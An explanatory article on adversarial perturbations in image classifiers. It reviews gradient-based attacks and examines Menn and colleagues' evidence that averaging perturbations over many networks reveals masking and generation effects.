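# Masking and generation effects in adversarial perturbations

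## What adversarial perturbations are and why they look like noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. The altered image, called an adversarial example, usually looks the same as the original to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep neural networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one brightness step out of 255, can make the Inception v3 network mislabel photographs. Researchers are still studying why networks have this weakness, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

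An adversarial perturbation usually looks like random speckle when it is amplified until visible and viewed alone. Two preprints argue that the speckle hides structure a person could recognise: Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, and Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. Their argument depends on how a classifier turns pixels into a label and how an attack determines which pixels to change.

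### Scores, gradients and the size of a change

A classifier takes in a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Most of the experiments described here use ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it produces 1,000 logits for each image.

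Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. It needs the gradient with respect to the image, which measures how fast the loss (or a chosen logit) rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes this gradient in one pass. Most attacks build their perturbations from the gradient, which can be displayed as a picture because it has one entry per pixel value.

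The size of a perturbation is often measured in two ways. Epsilon is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value; an epsilon of 0.02 is about five brightness steps out of 255. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which can stay small even when every pixel changes a little. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

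An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one chosen wrong label, called the target class. The distinction matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point this out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and for that reason they also ran a targeted attack towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

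### Why many tiny changes add up

It seems odd that changes of 2% or less per pixel could overturn a confident answer. The standard explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it is easiest to see with a linear score, in which each pixel value $x_i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

To lower this score as much as possible while changing each value by at most epsilon, the attacker subtracts epsilon from each value with a positive weight and adds epsilon to each value with a negative weight.

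$$x_i' = x_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(x') = s(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Every pixel now changes the score in the same direction, so the changes add up. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, the score falls by $\epsilon m n$. This drop grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel moves further than before. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and epsilon is 0.02, each value lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average, but the total drop is about 30.

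Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its signs have no relation to the signs of the weights. Its expected effect is zero, and in the example above (with all weights equally large) its typical effect is about 0.08. Random noise also has little effect on real networks. In the 2023 preprint, Menn and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.02 at every pixel value of 200 ImageNet images, and the average accuracy of four networks went from 81.8% to 82.0%. A perturbation with steps of the same size, but with signs computed by an attack on the network ResNet-50, reduced that network's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.0%.

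Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the linear picture holds for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual building blocks are designed to be close to linear so that they are easy to train, and Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. Carlini and Wagner found some support for it. They moved in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version, using 1,000 test images from each of two small-image datasets, and the target logit changed almost linearly (correlation above 0.9).

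*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the strict linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their scores are made up of many flat pieces joined at edges. Under the strict account, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the adversarial direction crossed more edges than a random direction did. This seems to rule out the strict account. It weakens the adding-up argument less, because a score can still rise fairly steadily along a path that crosses many small pieces. Carlini and Wagner's correlation suggests that it often does, at least for their own attack on small images.

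### Three attacks that use the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size epsilon along the sign of the loss gradient. The three attacks that matter most for the preprints recompute the gradient at each step, which would be unnecessary if the network were a single linear function.

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM, also called iterative FGSM) comes from Kurakin and colleagues. It repeats the sign step with a small step size $\alpha$, and after each step it clips the image so that no value lies more than epsilon from the original:

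$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big\}$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct class. BIM raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed budget, while the targeted version steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for the target class. On ImageNet, Menn and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.02 and 50 steps of 0.0008.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that is small and also changes the label, by minimising a sum of the two aims:

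$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_t$ is the logit of the target class. The second term is the amount by which the best other logit beats it, and the term stops falling once the target leads by a margin $\kappa$; the constant $c$ sets how much the label counts against the size. Carlini and Wagner treated only targeted attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library, gives the untargeted form, which penalises the lead of the correct class instead. (The two preprints disagree about their settings here. For untargeted attacks the 2022 text gives $c=1$ and $\kappa=0$ and the 2023 text gives 5 for both, although the accuracies they report for the attack are the same.)

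*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that alters the label. It treats the boundary between the current class and each other class as flat near the image, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. A final overshoot of 2% ensures that the image crosses the boundary. Because the method always steps toward the nearest boundary, it has no targeted form.

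These procedures use only scores and sizes, and none of them contains a term for what the perturbation looks like. So if a fin or a crest appears in a perturbation, it presumably came from the network's gradients.

### Transfer from one network to another

The source model is the network used to compute a perturbation, and a test model is another network on which the perturbation is tried. A perturbation transfers if it also fools a test model. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer from the start, between networks trained on different parts of the data. This matters because a perturbation that exploited only the accidents of one network's training should fail on another.

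How well perturbations transfer from one network to others varies a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed perturbations against just one of them. With an epsilon of 0.25, the twelve networks voting together got 87.9% of the images wrong. Those networks differed only in their random seeds, and the digits are simple. The effect is much weaker on ImageNet, with different architectures and an epsilon of 0.02. Menn and colleagues reported in 2022 that the BIM perturbations that cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0% left three other networks with an average accuracy of 63.3%, compared with about 81% on clean images. The average was 68.3% for DeepFool perturbations and 77.0% for Carlini-Wagner.

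Goodfellow and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions and have similar weights, so a step against one network's weights is partly a step against another's. If so, the ImageNet perturbations contain a part that works on many networks and a larger part that works mainly on ResNet-50. The linear account does not specify what the shared part looks like.

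### The puzzle, and two proposed reasons for the noise

People labelled the training images by visible features, such as the crest of a cock or the tyres of a car. A network that reproduces those labels on new photographs presumably relies on some of the same features. An attack should therefore have to alter them, and the perturbation should show some trace of a crest or a tyre. Menn and colleagues start from this argument. On ImageNet, however, a perturbation computed on a single network shows no such trace. When the researchers gave these perturbations to another network to label, it did about as well as guessing.

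Even a linear classifier can have damaging perturbations that look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. For a linear model, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation for a given epsilon, and at an epsilon of 0.25 it raised the error to 99%. Displayed as a picture, that perturbation had no obvious connection with the shapes of a 3 or a 7. However, Menn and colleagues found that on the same digits, perturbations from just one deep network contained recognisable shapes, so the speckled look is not universal and is more typical of photographs.

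They propose two reasons why the features stay hidden. One is that gradients are noisy and perturbations inherit the noise. An example that the 2023 preprint uses for a different purpose shows how this could happen. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness. A linear score then depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same score as weights of 3 and −2, and training only for correct labels does not favour the even pair. An attack on the uneven pair darkens one pixel and brightens its neighbour. Repeated over thousands of pixels, this would look like speckle, even if the pixels together covered a recognisable shape such as a fin.

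In BIM, taking the sign of the gradient makes the perturbation look noisier, because a pixel that hardly affects the score changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This can't fully explain the noise, since DeepFool keeps the relative sizes in the gradient and its single-model perturbations look like noise too.

The other proposed reason is that each network learns the visible features only partially. A network can recognise a car without using its whole outline, so an attack doesn't need to alter the whole outline either. The 2023 version focuses more on the network's limits, since its capacity is finite and training rarely finds the best possible weights. Either way, the perturbation alters only what that particular network has learned, and a few fragments of a shape are hard to see under heavy noise.

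Both reasons are hypotheses, and the 2023 preprint presents them as assumptions. Neither preprint directly measures how much of a shape a given network has learned. On a well-known rival view, the network responds to the speckle itself, which contains patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to a person. The hypotheses can be tested, however. If the noise differs between networks, and each network holds different fragments of the same features, then averaging many networks' perturbations for one image should cancel the noise and combine the fragments.

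Menn and colleagues report two forms of recognisable structure in adversarial perturbations. In the masking effect, which they see mostly in untargeted attacks, the perturbation contains a negative of the object's features, which lowers their contrast. In the generation effect, more common in targeted attacks, the perturbation adds features of another class.

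## Averaging perturbations from many networks

Menn and colleagues test their two hypotheses about the noise by computing a perturbation for the same image on each of many networks and averaging these perturbations pixel by pixel.

### The procedure on ImageNet

Menn and colleagues downloaded 274 networks of varied design from PyTorchCV, a public collection of trained models. They set four aside as test models (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception) and used the other 270 as source models. For the images they picked 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, among them great white shark, cock, cab and lemon, and took the first 10 validation images of each, 200 in all. Each image then goes through four steps:

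1. Make 10 copies of the image for one source model, and add different Gaussian noise (random values centred on zero) to each copy.
2. Run the attack on every copy, which gives 10 perturbations.
3. Do the same for all 270 source models, which gives 2,700 perturbations.
4. Take the mean of the 2,700 at each pixel value.

As a formula, with $m = 270$ networks and $n = 10$ copies:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

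$V_i$ is the perturbation that the attack computes on network $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is the noise in copy $j$ for that network. The noise is mild, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02 for BIM and 0.05 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The baseline is a perturbation computed on ResNet-50 alone.

The 200 images require 540,000 runs of each attack. The researchers limited DeepFool to the 10 classes with the highest logits, which cut its computing time about a hundredfold.

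### How much noise the averaging removes

If BIM moves a pixel value up by the full 0.02 on 60% of networks and down by the same amount on the other 40%, the mean change is +0.004. A single perturbation can't show this majority because it comes from only one network. If the directions were random, the mean over 270 networks would typically lie about 0.0012 from zero. The mean of +0.004 is more than three times as far from zero, so the majority shows up in the average.

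More generally, call the difference between one perturbation and the part common to all of them its error. Suppose that every error has standard deviation $s$, that errors from different networks are unrelated, and that errors from two copies on the same network have correlation $\rho$. The error left in the average then has standard deviation

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{mn}}$$

If all 2,700 errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2700}$, or about 52. If the ten copies on each network repeat the same error ($\rho = 1$), there are only 270 independent errors and the factor is about 16. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of about 22. Neither preprint reports this correlation, but it is probably well above zero, because each network's copies differ only by mild noise and its weights stay the same.

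Menn and colleagues also ran the procedure on two simpler datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The last two rows of the table show the same calculation for each.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | 270 | 66 | 100 |
| Noisy copies per model | 10 | 100 (DeepFool: 20) | 20 |
| Perturbations averaged | 2,700 | 6,600 (DeepFool: 1,320) | 2,000 |
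| Noise reduction if all errors are independent | 52-fold | 81-fold (DeepFool: 36-fold) | 45-fold |
| Noise reduction if copies on one model err together | 16-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |

The assumption that different networks err independently is harder to defend. Menn and colleagues call it likely, but the ImageNet networks all trained on the same dataset, and networks with related designs may make similar errors. If the errors of different networks had a correlation of even 0.01, averaging would reduce the noise less than 10-fold, no matter how many networks the researchers added.

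The peer-reviewed paper *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) supports the basic idea. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained sets of 30 networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and compared the gradients of the logits with respect to the same images. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the length of the mean gradient by the overall spread around it. For a single network it was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the noise was roughly twice as large as the signal. Averaging raises the ratio in proportion to the square root of the number of networks, which they calculated as a 5.5-fold increase for 30 networks and 7-fold for 50. If perturbations started from a ratio of 0.5, averaging those from 270 networks would raise it to about 8. That extrapolation is rough, because the study measured gradients rather than finished perturbations, and each set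 contained only one design.

Woerl and colleagues also give some evidence that a single network holds only fragments of the visible features. They generated images that maximise the logit of a class, once with a single network and once with the averaged gradients of 20. The images from 20 networks were often cleaner and seemed to show more complete features of the class. They describe this comparison as non-rigorous.

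### Noisy copies and SmoothGrad

Menn and colleagues added the noisy copies because they could not find enough networks. The idea comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, who wanted clearer sensitivity maps, which are pictures of the gradient that show how strongly each pixel affects the score of a class. Raw maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short distance in a random direction, too little for a person to see or for the label to change, and the gradient at a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. They reasoned that an average over the neighbourhood would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point:

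$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c\big(x + N_j(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

$M_c$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well and that the maps changed little with more than 50 noisy copies.

The preprints apply the same averaging to finished perturbations, with weaker noise (2% or 5% of the full range) and with many networks. Noisy copies and additional networks remove different kinds of noise. For example, a linear score has the same gradient at every image, so SmoothGrad returns the original weights, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out. For the two equally bright neighbouring pixels discussed earlier, with weights of 3 and −2, every noisy copy would give 3 and −2 again. A second network might have weights of −1 and 2, which give the same score. Averaging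 just these two networks gives 1 and 0, which is much closer to an even pair.

Averaging over noisy copies smooths out fluctuations around one image, while averaging over networks reduces random differences that arise from training. Measurements by Woerl and colleagues are consistent with this. When they applied SmoothGrad on top of another gradient-based method, the signal-to-noise ratio between networks was still below 1 (0.47 to 0.88). The 270 networks in the ImageNet experiment therefore probably matter more than the 10 noisy copies.

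It is less clear that the speckle is noise. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and that their method might sharpen maps for some other reason. The question is still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses *SmoothGrad* with about 50 noisy copies, calls it uncertain whether the fluctuations encode real features of the model or come from the limits of the method.

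### Calibrating the logits

Noise can change a network's answer before the attack begins. DeepFool, for example, can't start on a copy that the network already mislabels. Noise can also change which wrong class ranks highest, and so send some attacks towards a different class. Menn and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant to each logit:

$$f'(x + N + \delta) = f(x + N + \delta) + \big[f(x) - f(x + N)\big]$$

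Here $f$ is the list of logits and $\delta$ is the perturbation. At the start $\delta$ is zero and the right-hand side reduces to $f(x)$, so the attack begins with the logits of the clean image. Suppose the logits for cab and ambulance are 12 and 11 on the clean image but 10.8 and 11.2 on a noisy copy. The correction adds 1.2 to the cab logit and subtracts 0.2 from the ambulance logit, so cab again has the higher logit.

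The term in brackets doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the correction leaves each logit's gradient on the noisy copy unchanged. Each copy therefore still contributes a slightly different perturbation. The correction only affects which classes the attack compares and how heavily the loss weights each logit. Menn and colleagues justify the correction on the grounds that networks are nearly linear over short distances, and it becomes less exact as the perturbation grows.

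### Turning a perturbation into a picture

The values in an averaged perturbation are tiny and may be negative, so the researchers have to rescale them for display. For untargeted attacks, they multiply the perturbation by −1 and then match its mean and standard deviation to those of ImageNet images. They invert it because the masking effect darkens bright parts of the object, and inversion makes those parts appear bright in the picture. Matching the mean and standard deviation corrects a colour cast. Both operations treat every part of the picture alike, so they can make an existing outline easier to see but can't create a new one.

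For targeted attacks, the researchers instead scale up the perturbation until its largest value is 0.5 and add it to the image. With BIM at an epsilon of 0.02, they scale it up at least 25 times. Adding it to the image makes sense for features such as a crest, which are easier to judge in place on the bird. However, much of the visible detail then comes from the photograph, so a convincing picture is weaker evidence than one made from the perturbation alone. Smilkov and colleagues warn of a similar problem with multiplying a sensitivity map by the image, because an edge in the image can appear in the result even when the map has no edge there.

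Clipping can also leak the image into the picture, but more subtly. Attacks normally clip the adversarial example to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, but Menn and colleagues left this step out. With clipping, a pixel with value 1 can't get any brighter, so its perturbation is zero or negative, and the inverted picture shows it as bright. A pixel with value 0 comes out dark for the corresponding reason.

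This effect can be large. If the perturbations were pure noise, +0.02 or −0.02 at random, clipping would turn every +0.02 into zero at a pixel with value 1, and the average there would be −0.01. Without clipping, the average of 2,700 independent values would typically be about 0.0004 from zero. The average of the clipped noise would therefore show the brightest and darkest areas of the photograph quite clearly, even with no contribution from the networks. The researchers show a milder case with a lemon, whose clipped perturbation has brighter colours and contours closer to the photograph than the unclipped one. Leaving out the clipping was the right choice for studying structure, although some of the resulting adversarial examples contain pixel values that an ordinary image file could not store.

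### Whether the procedure creates the structure

Gaussian noise is the most obvious possible cause of the object features, so Menn and colleagues averaged one perturbation from each source model without adding any noise (the MM setting). The features still appeared across the experiment, though more faintly. They attribute this to having a tenth as many perturbations, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The ten noisy copies on each network apparently do remove some noise, because leaving out nine of them should have made little difference if they all repeated exactly the same error. The check covers only untargeted attacks on ImageNet, so it does not test the generation effect.

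They took similar care with the Square attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. It normally starts from a pattern of stripes that could survive averaging, so the researchers started it from zero instead. On CIFAR-10, they raised the noise for DeepFool to 0.1 because this made the perturbations easier to see. Choosing a setting by how visible the features are could favour the hypothesis, although the noise-free check on ImageNet doesn't depend on that setting.

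A harder problem is that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, can trace its edges without having learned anything about its content. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a toy network that applies one random 3-by-3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter responses are positive. This pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it, which makes the edge visible. Averaging over many random filters would not necessarily remove these edges, because their positions come from the image.

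A perturbation's resemblance to the object is therefore weak evidence that it contains what a network has learned about the object. As controls for sensitivity maps, Adebayo and colleagues propose recomputing them on networks with random weights and on networks trained with shuffled labels. Plain gradients pass because their maps change substantially. The equivalent control here would be to run the whole averaging procedure on 270 untrained networks, which neither preprint reports doing.

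There is some reason to think that untrained networks would not reproduce the masking effect. In the toy network, every positive response raises the score. In a full classifier with random weights, a response at an edge could raise or lower the score, so the edges should have different signs on different networks and largely cancel. Adebayo and colleagues saw something similar with two other kinds of map: after they randomised a network's top layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the signs no longer agreed with those of the original map. A negative survives averaging only if the signs agree across networks, which is a stricter condition than a visible outline. The averaged perturbations also fool the four test models far more often than single-model perturbations from another network do, which would be surprising if they were only edge maps. Still, edge responses might account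 for part of the pattern, and they are one possible source of the halos that Menn and colleagues noticed around many objects in 2022 and could not explain.

### Checkerboards from a single network

In one case from the 2022 preprint, averaging did bring out a pattern unrelated to the object. Menn and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each image, computed all the perturbations on one network and added them up. With noise of 0.05, faint checkerboard patterns appeared. With noise of 0.6, the patterns were more obvious and had a different spacing.

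The researchers suggest a link to an effect described in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). When backpropagation passes through a convolutional layer, it spreads each output's gradient over the small window of pixels from which the filter computed that output. If the window is three pixels wide and the filter moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so pixels along a row alternate between receiving one contribution and two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, in a regular grid. Other layers can add less orderly fine patterns.

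The grid stays in the same place for every noisy copy, so averaging the copies strengthens it relative to the noise. Averaging over networks with different layers should weaken it, because their grids differ, but any pattern common to most of the architectures would remain. Woerl and colleagues note the same limitation in their own method, which cancels the effects of random starting weights but not those of the architecture.

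Menn and colleagues argue that averaging preserves the essence of the perturbations, citing the fact that the averaged perturbations still work as attacks. The checkerboards fit that claim in a narrow sense, since the grid was presumably in all 1,000 perturbations. But they also show that a pattern can survive averaging because of how a network is built, even if a person would not use that pattern to recognise the object.

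### What the average leaves out

Averaging preserves only what many networks share. A pattern that fools one network and has no counterpart in the others shrinks to 1/270 of its size, even if it was the main reason the original attack worked. Much could be lost this way. Woerl and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio between 0.44 and 0.59, which means that the shared part accounts for only about 16% to 26% of a single gradient's squared length. The rest varies from one training run to another, even between networks of the same design.

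These percentages measure squared length rather than effect on the label, so we can't use them to work out how much of an attack's success comes from the shared part. But ResNet-50's perturbations transfer weakly to other networks, which suggests that the unshared part matters a good deal. An averaged perturbation is therefore better evidence of what many networks have in common than of why a particular network failed on a particular image.

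Averaging can also hide recognisable features. If each network added a crest to a hen in a different place, each perturbation might contain a crest while the average showed only a blur. Averaging is less likely to hide masking, because an object's negative has to appear where the object is in the photograph.

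## The masking effect: lowering the contrast of the object

DenseNet-121 labels one photograph from the ImageNet experiment as a tree frog, with a probability of 87.5%. The averaged perturbation for this photograph contains a frog-shaped pattern with its brightness reversed. When Menn and colleagues combined the photograph with this perturbation, the same network labeled the result as an African chameleon, with a probability of 81.0%.

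In the masking effect, the perturbation darkens the bright parts of the object and brightens the dark parts. This lowers the object's contrast, but by too little for a person to notice.

### The inner product of image and gradient

Both preprints explain masking through the inner product of the image and the gradient of the correct class's score. This inner product is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its gradient entry. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, so the inner product equals the score up to an additive constant.

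Take an object of two pixels, a bright one with value 0.8 and a dark one with value 0.2, and give them weights of +2 and −2. With an epsilon of 0.02, the attack subtracts 0.02 from the first pixel and adds 0.02 to the second:

$$2(0.80) - 2(0.20) = 1.20 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 2(0.78) - 2(0.22) = 1.12$$

The score falls from 1.20 to 1.12, and the contrast between the pixels falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The perturbation looks like a faint negative of the object, with light and dark reversed.

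However, the score can fall just as far without masking. Suppose the weights are −2 and +2 instead. The attack then moves the pixels to 0.82 and 0.18, which again lowers the score by 0.08 but raises the contrast to 0.64. If both pixels start at 0.5, the attack creates a contrast of 0.04. So a lower inner product means only that the attack works, not that it masks the object. The perturbation looks like a negative of the object only where the gradient resembles the object.

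Whether a given perturbation lowers contrast is easy to calculate. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values and mean $\bar{x}$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the variance of the pixel values roughly as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{2}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,\delta_i$$

The contrast falls when the sum is negative, meaning the perturbation tends to darken pixels that are brighter than average. Neither preprint reports this sum. Menn and colleagues instead rely on whether people and networks can recognise the object in the perturbation.

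In 2022 Menn and colleagues argued that the gradient resembles the object because a network must assign large gradient values to recognisable characteristics to classify the image correctly. This argument has some mathematical support. In a network with only linear layers and ReLUs (units that set negative values to zero) and no constant terms, each logit equals the inner product of the image and that logit's gradient, so a large logit requires some agreement between the two.

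The agreement can be very weak, though. If the image has a Euclidean length of 200 and the gradient a length of 2, a logit of 12 requires a cosine similarity of only 0.03, which is too small for anyone to see. Averaging over many networks would raise the similarity if the networks share the part of the gradient that agrees with the image. Real networks have constant terms, so the equality holds only loosely.

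The two-pixel example also shows why a loss of contrast alone probably can't explain the attacks. Score and contrast both fell by about 7%. Adding more pixels of the same kind would not change that percentage, because the original score would grow in proportion to the drop. A 7% drop changes the label only if another class already scores nearly as high, and most networks presumably still classify a photograph correctly when its contrast is slightly lower.

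If the model is treated as linear, a small epsilon does the most damage when many weights are large but their contributions nearly cancel on the clean image. A gradient made of such weights doesn't look much like the object, so an effective perturbation probably does more than fade the object. Reducing the object's contrast directly by the same amount and counting the errors would be a useful control, but neither preprint reports one.

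### How well people and networks recognise the object

Menn and colleagues tested how well people could recognise the 200 averaged BIM perturbations, inverted and rescaled for display. They divided the perturbations at random into four subsets, and 12 participants labelled each subset by choosing from the 20 classes in the experiment. After the researchers discarded the highest and lowest score in each subset, participants averaged 80.7% correct, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

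This is strong evidence that people can see the object. But the list of labels made the task easier, since a vague outline is enough to tell a teapot from a shark. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test with other attacks or with single-model perturbations, so their claim that single-model perturbations look like noise to people rests on example pictures and a test with a network.

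For the network test, the researchers used VGG-16 and took the class with the highest logit among the 20 as its answer. They halved the rescaled perturbations because this improved its accuracy. VGG-16 correctly classified 56% of the averaged BIM perturbations, 38% of those from each of the other two attacks, and about 5% of the single-model perturbations, which is the rate expected from guessing. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

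| Perturbations | Attack | ImageNet (chance 5%) | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | MNIST (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | BIM | 5.5% | 9% | 18% |
| Single-model | Carlini-Wagner | 4.5% | 10% | 46% |
| Single-model | DeepFool | 5.0% | 10% | 17% |
| Averaged | BIM | 56.0% | 63% | 57% |
| Averaged | Carlini-Wagner | 38.0% | 46% | 44% |
| Averaged | DeepFool | 38.0% | 21% | 68% |

On both sets of photographs, recognition is at about the level of guessing until the perturbations are averaged. On MNIST, by contrast, a single network's perturbation of a digit already has a readable shape. Averaging didn't improve recognition there with the Carlini-Wagner attack (46% before, 44% after). One possible reason is that some averaged perturbations also contained the shape of another digit, such as a 7 in the perturbation of a 1, and the test counted only the original digit as correct.

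The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over four test networks of different designs. The MNIST figures come from one test network that differs from the 100 source models only in its starting weights, so they are weaker evidence about whether other kinds of network would recognise the same shapes. The CIFAR-10 perturbations did not always show the whole object; for a dog, they showed mainly the face.

Two details of the setup for these smaller datasets don't make sense as written. The 2023 preprint describes taking the first 10 images from each of 10 classes, for a total of 200 images. That selection gives only 100, so the total is right only if it covers both datasets together. The MNIST percentages are all whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 images. The text also gives $c = 0$ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which must be a misprint because that value would remove the term that changes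 the label, and the best perturbation would then be no perturbation at all.

### Networks that label noise as a cat

A network labels every input, even pure noise, which complicates the recognition tests. Menn and colleagues noticed in 2022 that people had trouble making out the outlines in the averaged perturbations of CIFAR-10 cats, yet the test networks still labelled these perturbations as cats. So they gave the four networks 100 images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the dataset. DenseNet-40 labelled all of them as cats. PyramidNet-110 labelled 95% as cats and DIA-ResNet-164 labelled 77%, and both labelled the rest as birds. ResNet-56 labelled every noise image as a bird.

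The ImageNet test networks also assign most noise images to a single class. Of 1,000 noise images, VGG-16 labelled 98.9% as doormats, BN-Inception labelled 99.3% as chain mail, DenseNet-121 labelled 93.6% as prayer rugs and ResNet-50 labelled 78.8% as window screens. Menn and colleagues call such a label a complementary class. They suggest, but did not test, that networks use the cat and bird labels for anything they can't identify because these animals appear in so many shapes and postures, and that the ImageNet labels fill this role because their classes contain simple grids and squares.

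So for cats, a correct answer from a CIFAR-10 network is poor evidence that the perturbation contains a cat. The effect on the overall percentages is smaller. If a network recognises nothing and labels every image a cat, and one image in ten is a cat, it gets 10% right, the same as random guessing. The single-model results on CIFAR-10 (9%, 10% and 10%) are consistent with this.

We can correct for such a default in the same way as for guessing. If a network recognises a share $p$ of the perturbations in every class and labels the rest as cats, its measured accuracy is $p + 0.1(1-p)$. On CIFAR-10, this correction lowers the BIM result only slightly, from 63% to about 59%, but lowers the DeepFool result considerably, from 21% to about 12%. On ImageNet, the four favourite labels were not among the 20 permitted answers, and always giving the same permitted answer would have scored only 5%.

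### How well the averaged perturbations fool other networks

To compare attack strength fairly, Menn and colleagues gave all perturbations the same size. They kept only the sign of each value, multiplied it by 0.02 and added the result to the image. The table shows how many of the 200 ImageNet images each test model still classified correctly.

| Perturbation added | BN-Inception | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 (source of the single-model perturbations) | Average as printed |
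|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| Single-model: BIM | 64.0% | 58.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Single-model: Carlini-Wagner | 77.0% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 7.0% | 77.0% |
| Single-model: DeepFool | 68.0% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 4.5% | 68.3% |
| Averaged: BIM | 16.5% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Averaged: Carlini-Wagner | 22.0% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 18.5% | 19.7% |
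| Averaged: DeepFool | 15.0% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

Averaged perturbations of only 0.02 reduce accuracy from 81.8% to between 13.2% and 19.7% on networks that were not used to compute them.

The 2023 text describes 63.3% as the average of all four test models, but it is the average of the three that were not the source. Including the source, ResNet-50, would lower it to 47.5%. The printed averages for the averaged perturbations also match those three models, though including ResNet-50 would change them by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

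The ResNet-50 column best shows whether an attack needs visible structure. ResNet-50's own BIM perturbations reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, even though they look like noise and VGG-16 could not identify the objects they came from. The averaged BIM perturbations, in which most people could see the object, reduced it only to 13.0%. The other two attacks show the same pattern. An attack therefore doesn't need visible structure to succeed, and against the source model, the noisy perturbations work better than those with a visible object.

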